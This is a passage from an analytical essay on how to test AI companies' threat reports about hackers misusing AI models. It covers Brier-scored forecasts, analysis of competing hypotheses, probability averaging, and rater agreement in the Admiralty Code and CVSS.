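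These figures support a modest reform, which is for companies to adopt the seven American bands. Ordinary forecasters lost less than 1% of their accuracy with these bands, so a company would lose little by using them. It would lose much more by using "we assess" or "high confidence" in place of a likelihood, as some threat reports do. Words probably reduce accuracy more than the table suggests, because Friedman and colleagues assumed that readers take each word to mean the middle of its band. They also studied short-term forecasts, made an average of 76 days before the question closed.

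### Why "escalation" has no score

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the statement "This is an escalation", because there is no way to decide whether o is 1 or 0. Suppose a company makes this claim in 2026, and in 2027 hackers automate more of their attacks but steal less data. The company can say it was right because automation increased, and its critics can disagree because hackers stole less data. If neither automation nor the amount of stolen data changes much, the company can say that the escalation is still to come.

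Stastny and Lehner faced a similar problem with American intelligence reports, and their solution would work for threat reports too. In their invented example, a report states with moderate confidence that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence in the next year, and that one armed group might confront another. They turn this into the question of whether the two groups will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014. To count, the confrontation must cause at least 100 deaths within a week, including ten or more on each side, and a major news source must confirm them. The market's administrators decide whether these conditions are met.

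The new question is narrower than the original warning. If a third group started a massacre, the report would look perceptive, but the answer to the question would still be no. Testing a broad verdict therefore takes several questions. An analyst who calls state actors' use of AI agents an escalation presumably expects the practice to spread and do more damage, and defenders to have less time to respond. Those expectations might be written as the following three claims.

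| Event | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| At least three AI companies each publish a case from 2027 in which a state actor's AI agents broke into an organisation's network | By 31 March 2028 | Three incident responders who work for no AI company |
| A government cybersecurity agency confirms that one state operation run mainly by AI agents stole data from at least 20 organisations | By 31 December 2027 | A university researcher, using the agency's public statements |
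| Attackers exploit at least half of the software flaws on an agreed public list within 24 hours of the security update | Updates released in 2027 | A security firm that had no part in the forecast |

Analysts at each company would then give every claim a probability. If OpenAI's analysts gave the second claim 20% and Anthropic's gave it 70%, readers would learn straight away that the companies disagreed about future damage, not just the word "escalation". A weakness of the first claim is that it depends on what companies choose to publish. An analyst who expected more secrecy might give it a low probability while believing that such attacks were common.

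No one can tell from a few claims whether a company's analysts are well calibrated. If perfectly calibrated analysts give ten unrelated claims an 80% chance each, six or fewer will come true about one time in eight. With 100 such claims, it would be almost impossible for 60 or fewer to come true. Companies would need to publish dozens of forecasts, probably over several years, before anyone could compare their records.

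### How the companies' forecasts turned out

Some of the companies' best-known statements described the present and weren't forecasts. In February 2024, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave hackers only limited, incremental help. That judgment was about the models and hackers of that time, so the automated attacks of 2026 don't prove it wrong.

Google did make forecasts in its November 2025 report, but without dates or probabilities. The broadest was that AI use would "increasingly become commonplace" among hackers. This came true by any reasonable reading, and by May 2026 Google was describing AI use on an industrial scale. But the forecast was easy to make, because hackers were already using AI and the models were getting better and cheaper. Google's analysts could have put the chance at 95% just by expecting the trend to continue, and they would have received an excellent score of 0.0025.

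Google made a more specific forecast about the unfinished program that had Gemini rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software, calling it an early sign of how hackers would "likely augment their campaigns". The Russian group that Anthropic and Microsoft both studied in 2026 largely bears this out, because its AI agents rebuilt malware after each detection. The agents did this work on the attackers' side rather than inside the malware, so by a strict standard the forecast might be only partly right. It is still the most impressive of Google's forecasts, because the evidence for it came from other companies.

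Google also said that it had only begun to see malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running, and that it expected such malware "to increase in the future". There is less evidence for this forecast. Google described another such program in February 2026, but one more case doesn't establish an increase. To test the forecast, someone would have to count such programs over two equal periods, using the same detection methods.

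In November 2025 Anthropic claimed a "fundamental shift", which implied that other hackers would adopt the Chinese group's method. Less than a year later, in September 2026, Anthropic reported that this method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Google's autumn 2026 cases of automated attacks by a criminal and by Russian-speaking hackers partly support this, since they show that the method has spread beyond one state-sponsored group.

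The words "every class" are harder to assess. The hackers in Anthropic's report fall into three broad classes: suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, and politically motivated individuals. One case in each would be enough to make the statement true. If Anthropic investigated 100 operations in each class and only 3% of hackers used the new method, there would still be about an 86% chance of finding at least one example in each class. Anthropic also selected its published cases for being notable and novel, which makes such examples even more likely to appear in the report.

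Anthropic was also judging its own forecast. Its staff made the original claim, decided what counted as the same operating model, and looked for it in records of Claude's use. As with the rising risk scores, better detection may explain some of the apparent spread. Hackers who want an agent to run their attacks may also prefer Claude to other models, in which case Anthropic would see more of this method than other companies do. The company also has an interest in showing that its warning was justified. Anthropic's staff may still be right, but they could have reached the same conclusion if the method had spread much less.

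The Canadian researchers guarded against part of this problem by having outside experts judge outcomes, but the two experts agreed on only 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged. Another AI company is the natural outside judge for a forecast about AI misuse. If Anthropic had predicted in 2025 what share of hacking operations would use AI agents by September 2026, OpenAI and Google could have checked the figure against the accounts they had banned.

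## Structured analytic techniques and what tests of them found

Scoring forecasts reveals an analyst's mistakes only after the event. Intelligence agencies also try to prevent mistakes during the analysis, mainly with *structured analytic techniques*, which are written procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. Most need only a pen and paper, so an AI company could start using them immediately. But agencies adopted the techniques with little testing, and later tests have mostly had discouraging results.

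The best-known techniques come from Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA in 1999, collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986 about ordinary habits of thought that distort how analysts weigh evidence, explain events and estimate probabilities. He was particularly concerned about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to discount the rest.

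Heuer's methods were largely optional until after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which official reviews linked to intelligence failures. The case for the invasion relied partly on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of working on Iraqi biological weapons. Confirmation bias became a popular explanation for intelligence agencies' mistake about those weapons. In 2004 Congress required American agencies to use such techniques, and Britain and other countries made similar reforms.

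An AI company's investigators face the same danger. Someone who has spent weeks watching an AI agent attack networks may see every new log entry as evidence of a historic change, while a colleague who has read a thousand clumsy phishing requests may see the same entry as just another clumsy request.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

In *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), an analyst compares each piece of evidence with several explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Heuer's own chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the eight-step method a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

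Suppose an AI company discovers that a state hacking group used its model to write a program, and that the program broke into a port authority's mail server. The company wants to know how much uplift the model provided over free tools. The analyst begins by listing hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility:

- **New capability:** the group could not have written the program with free tools.
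- **Speed-up:** the group could have written it, but would have needed at least twice as long.
- **Little help:** the group could have written it in less than twice the time.

The analyst then lists the relevant evidence in a matrix, with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis. Working along each row, the analyst enters −2 if the evidence is highly inconsistent with a hypothesis, −1 if it is inconsistent, and 0 if it fits the hypothesis or has no bearing on it.

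| Evidence | New capability | Speed-up | Little help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program broke into the port authority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model wrote most of the program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The group wrote a similar program two years ago, before it used AI | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| The earlier program took three months, and this one took nine days | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The operators asked basic questions about the encryption they needed | 0 | −1 | −1 |
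| The company's testers failed to build the program in three weeks with a free model | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **−1** | **−4** |

In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that doesn't help separate the hypotheses. Here that means the first two rows, which are probably the facts a journalist would put in the headline. The break-in is evidence of harm, but the group could have done the same harm with a program it wrote alone. The model's large share of the writing also fits all three hypotheses, because a free model might have written the same code. The other four rows do separate the hypotheses, but the company could get only one of them, the questions about encryption, from just its own logs. The other three require outside information or further tests.

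The analyst adds up the scores and finds the least evidence against a speed-up, then checks how much that result depends on a few items. If the group had bought the earlier program from a contractor, the third and fourth rows would no longer be evidence about the group's own abilities. Without them, the totals become 0, −1 and −3, and "new capability" has the least evidence against it. The conclusion therefore depends on who wrote a program two years ago, which makes it worth another call to the security firm that studied the program.

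Finally, the analyst reports how likely all three hypotheses are, including the rejected ones, and lists future observations that would change the conclusion. For example, if the company banned the group and the group soon wrote an equally good program, the "new capability" hypothesis would look much less plausible.

### Three simpler techniques

In a *key assumptions check*, analysts write down their assumptions and ask how the conclusion would change if each one were false. The check suits severity verdicts because they often rest on assumptions about things a company can't see. When OpenAI first rated Stop News, it assumed that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were real. Writing that assumption down might have prompted someone to ask the websites about the partnerships, though it wouldn't have revealed the deception by itself.

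Analysts can also agree in advance on *indicators*, observable events that would support or undermine a judgment. A company might decide in January that it will announce a "new phase" only if AI-driven malware appears in at least five separate operations and investigators confirm that it worked in three of them. When an impressive case arrives in June, the analysts can't lower that threshold unnoticed. If Google had published such a list in 2025, readers could have worked out why, within three months, it gave such different descriptions of two similar programs that used Gemini.

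*Devil's advocacy* assigns someone to argue against the team's favoured conclusion. The advocate would challenge a verdict of "fundamental shift" by arguing that the hackers could have done as well with ordinary tools, and a verdict of "incremental efficiency" by looking for something they could not have done without AI. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends both devil's advocacy and a repeated form of ACH for people responding to cyberattacks, partly because these methods focus attention on evidence that could disprove a theory.

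The research on devil's advocacy is mixed. Some reviewers have found support for it, and one found that conflict within a group tends to improve analysis. But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, summarizing earlier studies, reports that formal devil's advocacy may backfire by making people more confident in their existing view, and that authentic dissent works better. If a company has someone who really doubts the verdict, that person would therefore be a better choice of advocate.

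### Experiments with ACH

The most detailed test used 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned half of the analysts to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it. The others could work as they liked and received the training afterwards.

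All 50 read about a man from an invented region and had to work out which of four tribes he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. Because the information was numerical, the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda tribe and a 31% chance of belonging to the next most likely tribe.

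| | With ACH | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered which evidence separated the hypotheses | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the conclusion | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

ACH made the analysts more thorough in several ways, but hardly any more accurate. Random guessing would have picked the right tribe 25% of the time, so neither group did well.

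Most of the trained analysts also didn't follow the method. Only five of the 25 used ACH's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen added up the evidence for and against, as most of the untrained analysts did. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts practise it, and strict use might produce different results. But strict use may be hard to achieve. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

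Organisations also change the method. Analysts following a British Defence Intelligence manual score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This differs considerably from Heuer's rule, so two agencies could both report using ACH and draw different conclusions from the same evidence. AI companies could easily end up in the same position.

After the main task, the 50 analysts gave a separate probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe, but they averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The average error was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, compared with 33 for random numbers. Chance could explain the differences between the groups, so these results are better evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm.

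The analysts who used ACH were much better than the untrained group at recognising useful evidence. Their ratings of the 12 clues had a correlation of 0.68 with how much each clue helped, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. In the untrained group, analysts who rated the clues well also gave more accurate probabilities, but this wasn't true of those who used ACH. ACH may have helped analysts find the best evidence but given them a poor way of combining it.

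*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports another experiment, in which people playing the part of analysts judged the probability of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. The method didn't improve accuracy, and it made the probabilities less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more often. A procedure based on Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, didn't improve accuracy either, so the problem isn't confined to Heuer's scoring rule.

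Participants in both of these experiments got exact figures from perfectly reliable sources, which intelligence analysts rarely do. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates a more realistic task, which was to decide in six cases whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came as phrases such as "highly likely" and as statements from informants graded for reliability. ACH again brought no advantage, and people who used it were slightly less likely to give the same answer to two cases that differed only in surface details. They also gave weight to worthless evidence. A statement as likely to be false as true had about 30% of the influence of a perfectly reliable one.

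Other researchers have also found little benefit from ACH. A test of the version taught by Britain's Cabinet Office, using a scenario based on the real intelligence about Iraqi weapons, showed no significant effect on confirmation bias. But the test was so small that it would have missed a medium-sized benefit more than half the time. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), people with and without ACH both gave more weight to evidence of innocence, so the bias towards guilt that ACH was meant to correct didn't appear. The people using ACH also failed to apply it properly.

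The most encouraging result comes from one of the earliest experiments, reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. The experienced analysts had shown less bias to begin with. The experiment divided just 24 people among four conditions, so its result justifies little beyond further research. Still, many AI investigators come from engineering or security and have never trained as intelligence analysts, so they may have more to gain from ACH than the analysts in the later experiments.

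Reviewers have disagreed sharply about this evidence. In 2017, one reviewer of 12 core techniques concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible" evidence base, which was generous given how small the experiments were at the time. Two later reviewers of six experiments found little or no overall benefit and advised agencies to stop requiring ACH. One of the two had helped run several of those experiments, so the negative findings are less independent than their number suggests. However, other researchers ran the Cabinet Office and legal tests, and they found no benefit either.

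### Why a careful procedure can fail

Part of the problem is Heuer's scoring, which counts evidence against a hypothesis but ignores evidence for it. Suppose one hypothesis has four strong pieces of evidence supporting it and one strongly contradicting it, while a rival has no supporting evidence and one piece mildly against it. ACH scores the first hypothesis −2 and the rival −1, so it ranks the rival higher.

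The scores also depend on choices the method leaves open. It doesn't define "consistent", so one analyst may ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and another how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. It also doesn't fix the boundary between −1 and −2. In the port authority case, an analyst who gave the group's earlier program −1 instead of −2 would find "new capability" and "speed-up" tied.

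Overlapping evidence causes a similar problem. If the analyst split the questions about encryption into two rows, one for the questions and one for the gap in knowledge behind them, the speed-up hypothesis would fall to −2 and tie with "new capability". In the experiment with three hypotheses, ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

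ACH also doesn't account for how common each explanation is. Suppose a company has 1,000 past operations on file. AI provided a new capability in 50 of them, sped up the work in 350 and helped little in 600. Suppose also that evidence like that in the matrix appears in 20% of the first kind, 30% of the second and 2% of the third, which is 10, 105 and 12 operations, or 127 in all. A speed-up is the right explanation in 105 of those 127, or 83%, so ACH got this right. But "little help", which ranked last by a wide margin in the matrix, is slightly more likely than "new capability" because such operations are so common.

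Karvetski and Mandel describe a broader criticism by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), that agencies assume a structured method will be more reliable than an analyst's unaided judgment and overlook the inconsistency that each vague step can introduce. Karvetski and Mandel add that a long procedure may distract analysts from the subject itself, which would harm the best analysts' work most. Critics have also warned that a technique designed to counter one bias can push people into the opposite one. For example, a procedure meant to restrain overconfidence could have made the underconfident Canadian forecasters even more cautious.

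*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that a frequent defense of the techniques, that an imperfect method is better than nothing, is probably wrong. The experiments show that it isn't safe to assume ACH helps, though they don't prove that it makes analysis worse. Training and paperwork also take time that an investigator could spend tracing victims.

### The case for written reasoning

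A better defence of the techniques is that they let other people inspect an analyst's reasoning, whether or not they make it more accurate. According to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), which discusses a textbook Heuer co-wrote, breaking a problem into steps opens an analyst's thinking to review and criticism, which helps people work together across offices and agencies. Gustafson adds in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that analysts need feedback to become more accurate, and that reviewers can give better feedback when they can audit the work. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) lists a common terminology as one purpose of its own primer on the techniques.

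This argument applies strongly to AI companies, whose verdicts are hard to compare because readers see little of the reasoning behind them. If OpenAI and Anthropic each published a matrix for the same operation, readers could see whether the companies disagreed about the facts, what the facts implied, or which hypotheses to consider. A company could withhold the details of its logs and still say that a piece of evidence counted against the "new capability" hypothesis.

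But the written record has to match the analyst's reasoning, and in the British experiment it often didn't. More than a third of the analysts using ACH reached a conclusion that differed from the one their matrix supported. Only one of the 25 applied the scores consistently from row to row. An auditor would have learned little from these matrices about why the analysts decided as they did.

Yet Dhami and colleagues could find these mismatches in the ACH group because every analyst had left a matrix. In the other group, they could make the same comparison for only 16 of 25 analysts, all of whom had been consistent. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the defence, that written steps help catch errors if someone reviews them.

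The experiments also didn't test whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses, where it might be more useful. Participants received a complete list of hypotheses, so almost everyone considered all of them. An investigator studying real misuse has to come up with the list, and may never ask whether a free model would have served the hackers equally well. The researchers argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. This argument is reasonable when applied to combining evidence, but weaker when applied to remembering to consider alternatives.

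A RAND pilot study of real intelligence reports, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), found that reports using the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than others did. The study didn't measure accuracy, and analysts who chose to use the techniques may have been more thorough anyway. The sample was also small, with 63 documents, and only six of its 29 CIA assessments explicitly used the techniques. Artner and colleagues concluded that American agencies were using the techniques more but not systematically evaluating them. They suggested controlled experiments and interviews with analysts and readers as next steps, but the agencies didn't fund a continuation.

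### Correcting and averaging probabilities

The experiments with ACH also tested two simple statistical methods, which worked much better. Both use the probabilities analysts have already given, so analysts don't have to change how they think.

One method corrects probabilities that don't add up. Suppose an analyst gives the three hypotheses about the port authority 50%, 60% and 40%, which makes 150%. Dividing each figure by the total gives 33%, 40% and 27%:

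corrected pᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

Researchers also use a version that finds the valid probabilities closest to the original ones. Here it subtracts the same amount from each figure and gives about 33%, 43% and 23%. In the experiment with the four tribes, this version cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and simple division would have cut it to 13. Neither version changes how an analyst's hypotheses rank, so an analyst who favours the wrong one will still favour it.

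The other method is to average the judgments of several analysts. Suppose three investigators assess the port authority case separately.

| | New capability | Speed-up | Little help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (gave 50%, 60%, 40%) | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Dan (gave 20%, 60%, 20%) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Erin (gave 15%, 75%, 60%) | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Average after correction | 21% | 50% | 29% |

Correcting and then averaging the answers of all 50 British analysts reduced the error by 61%, to 9 points. Most of the improvement from averaging came with only three analysts, so even a small threat intelligence team could benefit.

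Part of that improvement came from averaging itself, which pulls extreme figures towards the middle. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes steadily more accurate as the group grew, and it did not improve the ranking produced by random numbers. Evidently each analyst knew a little that the others didn't.

Karvetski and colleagues also found that correcting and averaging people's judgments made them much more accurate. Averages of the judgments people made before using ACH were more accurate than averages of those they made afterwards, and the gap widened as the groups grew. This evidence suggests that a company would do better to ask two more colleagues for their probabilities than to train one analyst in ACH.

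A further step, giving more weight to people whose probabilities need less correction, has had mixed results. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, tested it with data from two earlier studies, one of 58 people and one of 2,858. Weighting improved accuracy on both general knowledge and statistical problems, but the strongest forms sometimes reduced it. A person's coherence on one task was also only a limited guide to their accuracy on another. Among the British analysts, weighting did slightly worse than a plain average, which is also easier to explain in a threat report.

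Brief training in probability may help too. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts similar problems before and immediately after a short lesson in turning probabilities into counts of cases, like the 1,000 operations above. Before the lesson, 53% always chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable, and afterwards 83% did. Their probabilities also followed Bayes's theorem more closely, though a test straight after a lesson can't show how long the effect lasts.

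*Individuals vs. BARD* describes a programme in which the American intelligence community's research agency funded four academic teams to develop software for structured reasoning in groups. The BARD team's software records people's knowledge as a network of causes and probabilities. Such a network can show that two pieces of evidence share a source, which ACH cannot do, but drawing one takes more work than filling in a matrix.

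An AI company could use averaging with very little preparation. Several investigators would each give probabilities for the same three hypotheses before discussing the case, and the company would publish the average with the highest and lowest figures. The range matters because an average of 21% for "new capability" doesn't show that Carla thought it more than three times as likely as Erin did. But if all three investigators have read only the company's own logs, they may all miss the same things the hackers did elsewhere, and averaging won't correct for that. Adding an analyst from a security firm that has seen the victim's network would probably improve the estimate more than adding a fourth colleague.

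## How far trained raters agree

Analysts who average their probabilities are at least using the same units, but investigators who sort cases into severity categories may not be. One may call "escalation" what another calls "incremental gain". No later event shows who was right, so the most direct test is to have several people rate the same cases and compare their ratings. Researchers in intelligence and computer security have done this and found that trained people using a written scale often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

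### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two AI companies, Cedar and Elm, rate the same 100 cases.

| | Elm: incremental | Elm: escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar: incremental | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Cedar: escalation | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two companies agree on 75 cases, but they would often agree even if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions, because both call most cases "incremental". Both would choose "incremental" in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases and "escalation" in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, so chance alone would produce 71% agreement.

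*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually reach:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.14

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cedar and Elm score so low because they hardly agree about which cases are escalations. Of the 30 cases that at least one of them called an escalation, both did so for only five, and chance would have produced three.

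Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each company had used each word half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.50. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the raters were careless or that nearly all the cases were alike, and readers need the full table to tell which.

*Weighted kappa* suits ordered scales. It gives partial credit for near misses, so ratings of 2 and 3 on the Breakout Scale count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 2 and 6. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) suits numerical scores such as ARiES. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters.

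An ordinary correlation isn't a good substitute. If Elm always scored cases 20 points higher than Cedar, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, even though the companies never gave a case the same score.

### The Admiralty Code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The American army used these labels in the 1970s:

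| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A doubtful story from a usually reliable source is rated B4, where the letter rates the source and the number rates the story. Under the army's manual, officers were to judge the two independently, since a good source can pass on a false rumour.

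Officers seldom rated a source's reliability separately from the accuracy of its information. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from an army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had any ratings. When officers did rate a report, they chose a letter and number from the same row of the table 87% of the time, and 74% of all ratings were B2. Some matching is natural, because reliable sources do tend to supply true information. But if two officers each gave B2 to 74% of reports at random, they would agree on B2 for 55% of them, so high raw agreement on this code would mean little.

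In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the school's answers. The officers' ratings differed from the school's about one time in seven for the source, but about half the time for the information. A flow diagram that led them to a rating through simple questions didn't improve the results.

Samet tested how 37 army captains near the end of their intelligence training interpreted the codes, twice, two weeks apart. He left out 12 others because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results may make the code look better than it is. In one task, the captains gave the probability that a reported event would happen for each of the 25 codes from A1 to E5. They ranked the codes in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains. But for a typical code, the highest and lowest probabilities were more than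 40 percentage points apart. When the captains saw only the number from a code, one took "possibly true" to mean 40% and another 80%. Even "confirmed by other sources" ranged from 70% to 100%.

Companies could have the same problem with severity. Two teams might always agree on which of two operations is worse, yet one might call both severe and the other neither. A ranking exercise would not reveal this disagreement.

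Ten of the captains treated the letter and number as unrelated, as the manual required. The other 27 expected them to match, and when Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly judge the two independently. He suggested replacing the code with a single probability that a report is true. This makes sense for the Admiralty Code, because a source's record matters mainly as evidence of whether its reports are true. It would work poorly for severity, because harm and uplift are different things and merging them would lose information that readers need.

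Samet also noticed that levels 2 to 5 describe how likely the information is to be true, while level 1 describes the evidence for it. So if several sources repeat the same highly improbable story, an officer could justify rating it either 1 or 5.

More recent research has focused on whether analysts read the code the same way twice. In 2023, Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported that analysts gave more consistent answers when the letter and number matched, as in A1, than when they conflicted, as in A5. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (2025), Kelly, Budescu and colleagues tested this on 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. For each of six codes, participants rated from 0 to 100 how accurate and informative information with that code would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered the same questions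 again later in the session.

This time the analysts' answers were least consistent for the matching codes. Kelly and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 data with their own error formula, and the earlier result disappeared there too. The average error was 0.30 for matching codes, 0.23 for codes in sharp conflict and 0.20 for those in between. The older formula tends to give small errors to answers near the ends of the scale, where ratings of codes like A1 and E5 usually fall, and the new formula does roughly the opposite. When the researchers compared only codes with similar average ratings, one of two tests supported the 2023 finding, so the question remains open. Anyone who tests severity ratings should choose the statistic before seeing the data.

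The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, the letter counted for more than the number, but for most other questions the two counted about equally. A company that asks its investigators how "worrying" a case is may similarly get different ratings from one that asks how "harmful" it is.

The analysts and the public responded in similar ways, although 62% of the analysts knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public. In 2019, Irwin and Mandel proposed that analysts work through a list of questions whenever they evaluate information. Kelly and colleagues suggest testing such structured methods. The army's flow diagram failed, which is a reason to test the list before adopting it.

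### Rating intelligence reports

ODNI's evaluators grade intelligence reports against its analytic standards, using the scale that van Gelder criticised. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people would give the same report the same grade. Their 15 raters were humanities researchers and doctoral students who were used to marking essays but had never worked with the scale. In a two-hour session, the raters marked sample reports, compared their marks in groups of three, and argued about the differences until they agreed on how to apply each standard. They then spent four working days rating 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, without discussing them.

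The researchers calculated the ICC for one rater and for the averaged scores of larger groups. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

| Raters averaged | ICC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

With one rater, only about 37% of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports. Averaging several raters' scores helps because strict and lenient scores partly cancel out. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, though that may not always be enough. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for three raters could plausibly have been between 0.42 and 0.80, depending on who the three raters were.

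They also found a way to use fewer raters. One standard covers whether a report uses effective visual information "where appropriate", and the raters disagreed badly about it. When the researchers dropped that standard, three raters reached an ICC of 0.76, almost as good as six raters using the full scale. A company whose investigators disagree should therefore check whether one bad question is the cause before it hires more investigators.

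The reports in this experiment were simple, and each problem came with all the information needed to solve it. Experienced evaluators might be more consistent than these novices, but real reports are harder to judge, so an agency's results could be better or worse.

Even a very reliable grade wouldn't show that a report was right. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) examines three tests agencies have used: whether a report met the standards, whether its judgments were accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds none of them perfect.

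### Scoring software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the closest of these systems to a cyber severity score. Companies use it to decide which flaws in their software to fix first. An evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system and how much confidential data is at risk. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and the score falls into a band: none, low, medium, high or critical. According to the official specification, a flaw's score should not depend on who scores it.

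Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four security problems each, and concentrated on three of the eight questions.

One question was whether the victim has to do something for an attack to succeed. Wunder and colleagues tested it with two versions of a common website flaw that lets attackers run their own code in a visitor's browser. In one version, the victim has to click on a malicious link, and 76% of raters gave the official answer, "required". In the other, the code is already on a page and attacks anyone who visits it. The official answer is still "required", because the victim has to open the page, but only 58% of raters gave it. At that rate, two randomly chosen raters would agree about 51% of the time, roughly as often as if they had each tossed a coin.

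Participants also judged whether an attack comes over a network or from the victim's own computer. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% correctly chose the network. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF triggers, about 60% correctly chose the local computer and 40% chose the network. One participant explained that the PDF "comes from the network". The researchers had taken both flaws from the official book of worked examples, so the correct answers were already public.

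The worst results came from the "Scope" question, which asks whether an attack can affect anything beyond the flawed component's own security boundary. About 60% of users answered no for each of the five flaws in the test, although the official answer was yes for two of them. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". Because the share answering no hardly changed between flaws, it probably depended more on how people understood the question than on the flaws.

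Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, mixed in with two that were new to them, and 68% of them put at least one of the repeated problems in a different severity band.

| Problem | People | Lower band | Same band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a web page | 32 | 5 | 19 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its software version | 32 | 5 | 21 | 6 |
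| Adobe Acrobat flaw | 27 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Missing protection against malicious scripts | 27 | 8 | 12 | 7 |

Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 rising and 24 falling. Noise of this kind matters most when judging a single case. Over hundreds of cases it largely cancels out, so careless scoring is unlikely to explain a rise as large as the one in Anthropic's risk scores between 2025 and 2026. A consistent difference in how two companies score would not cancel out, however many cases they scored.

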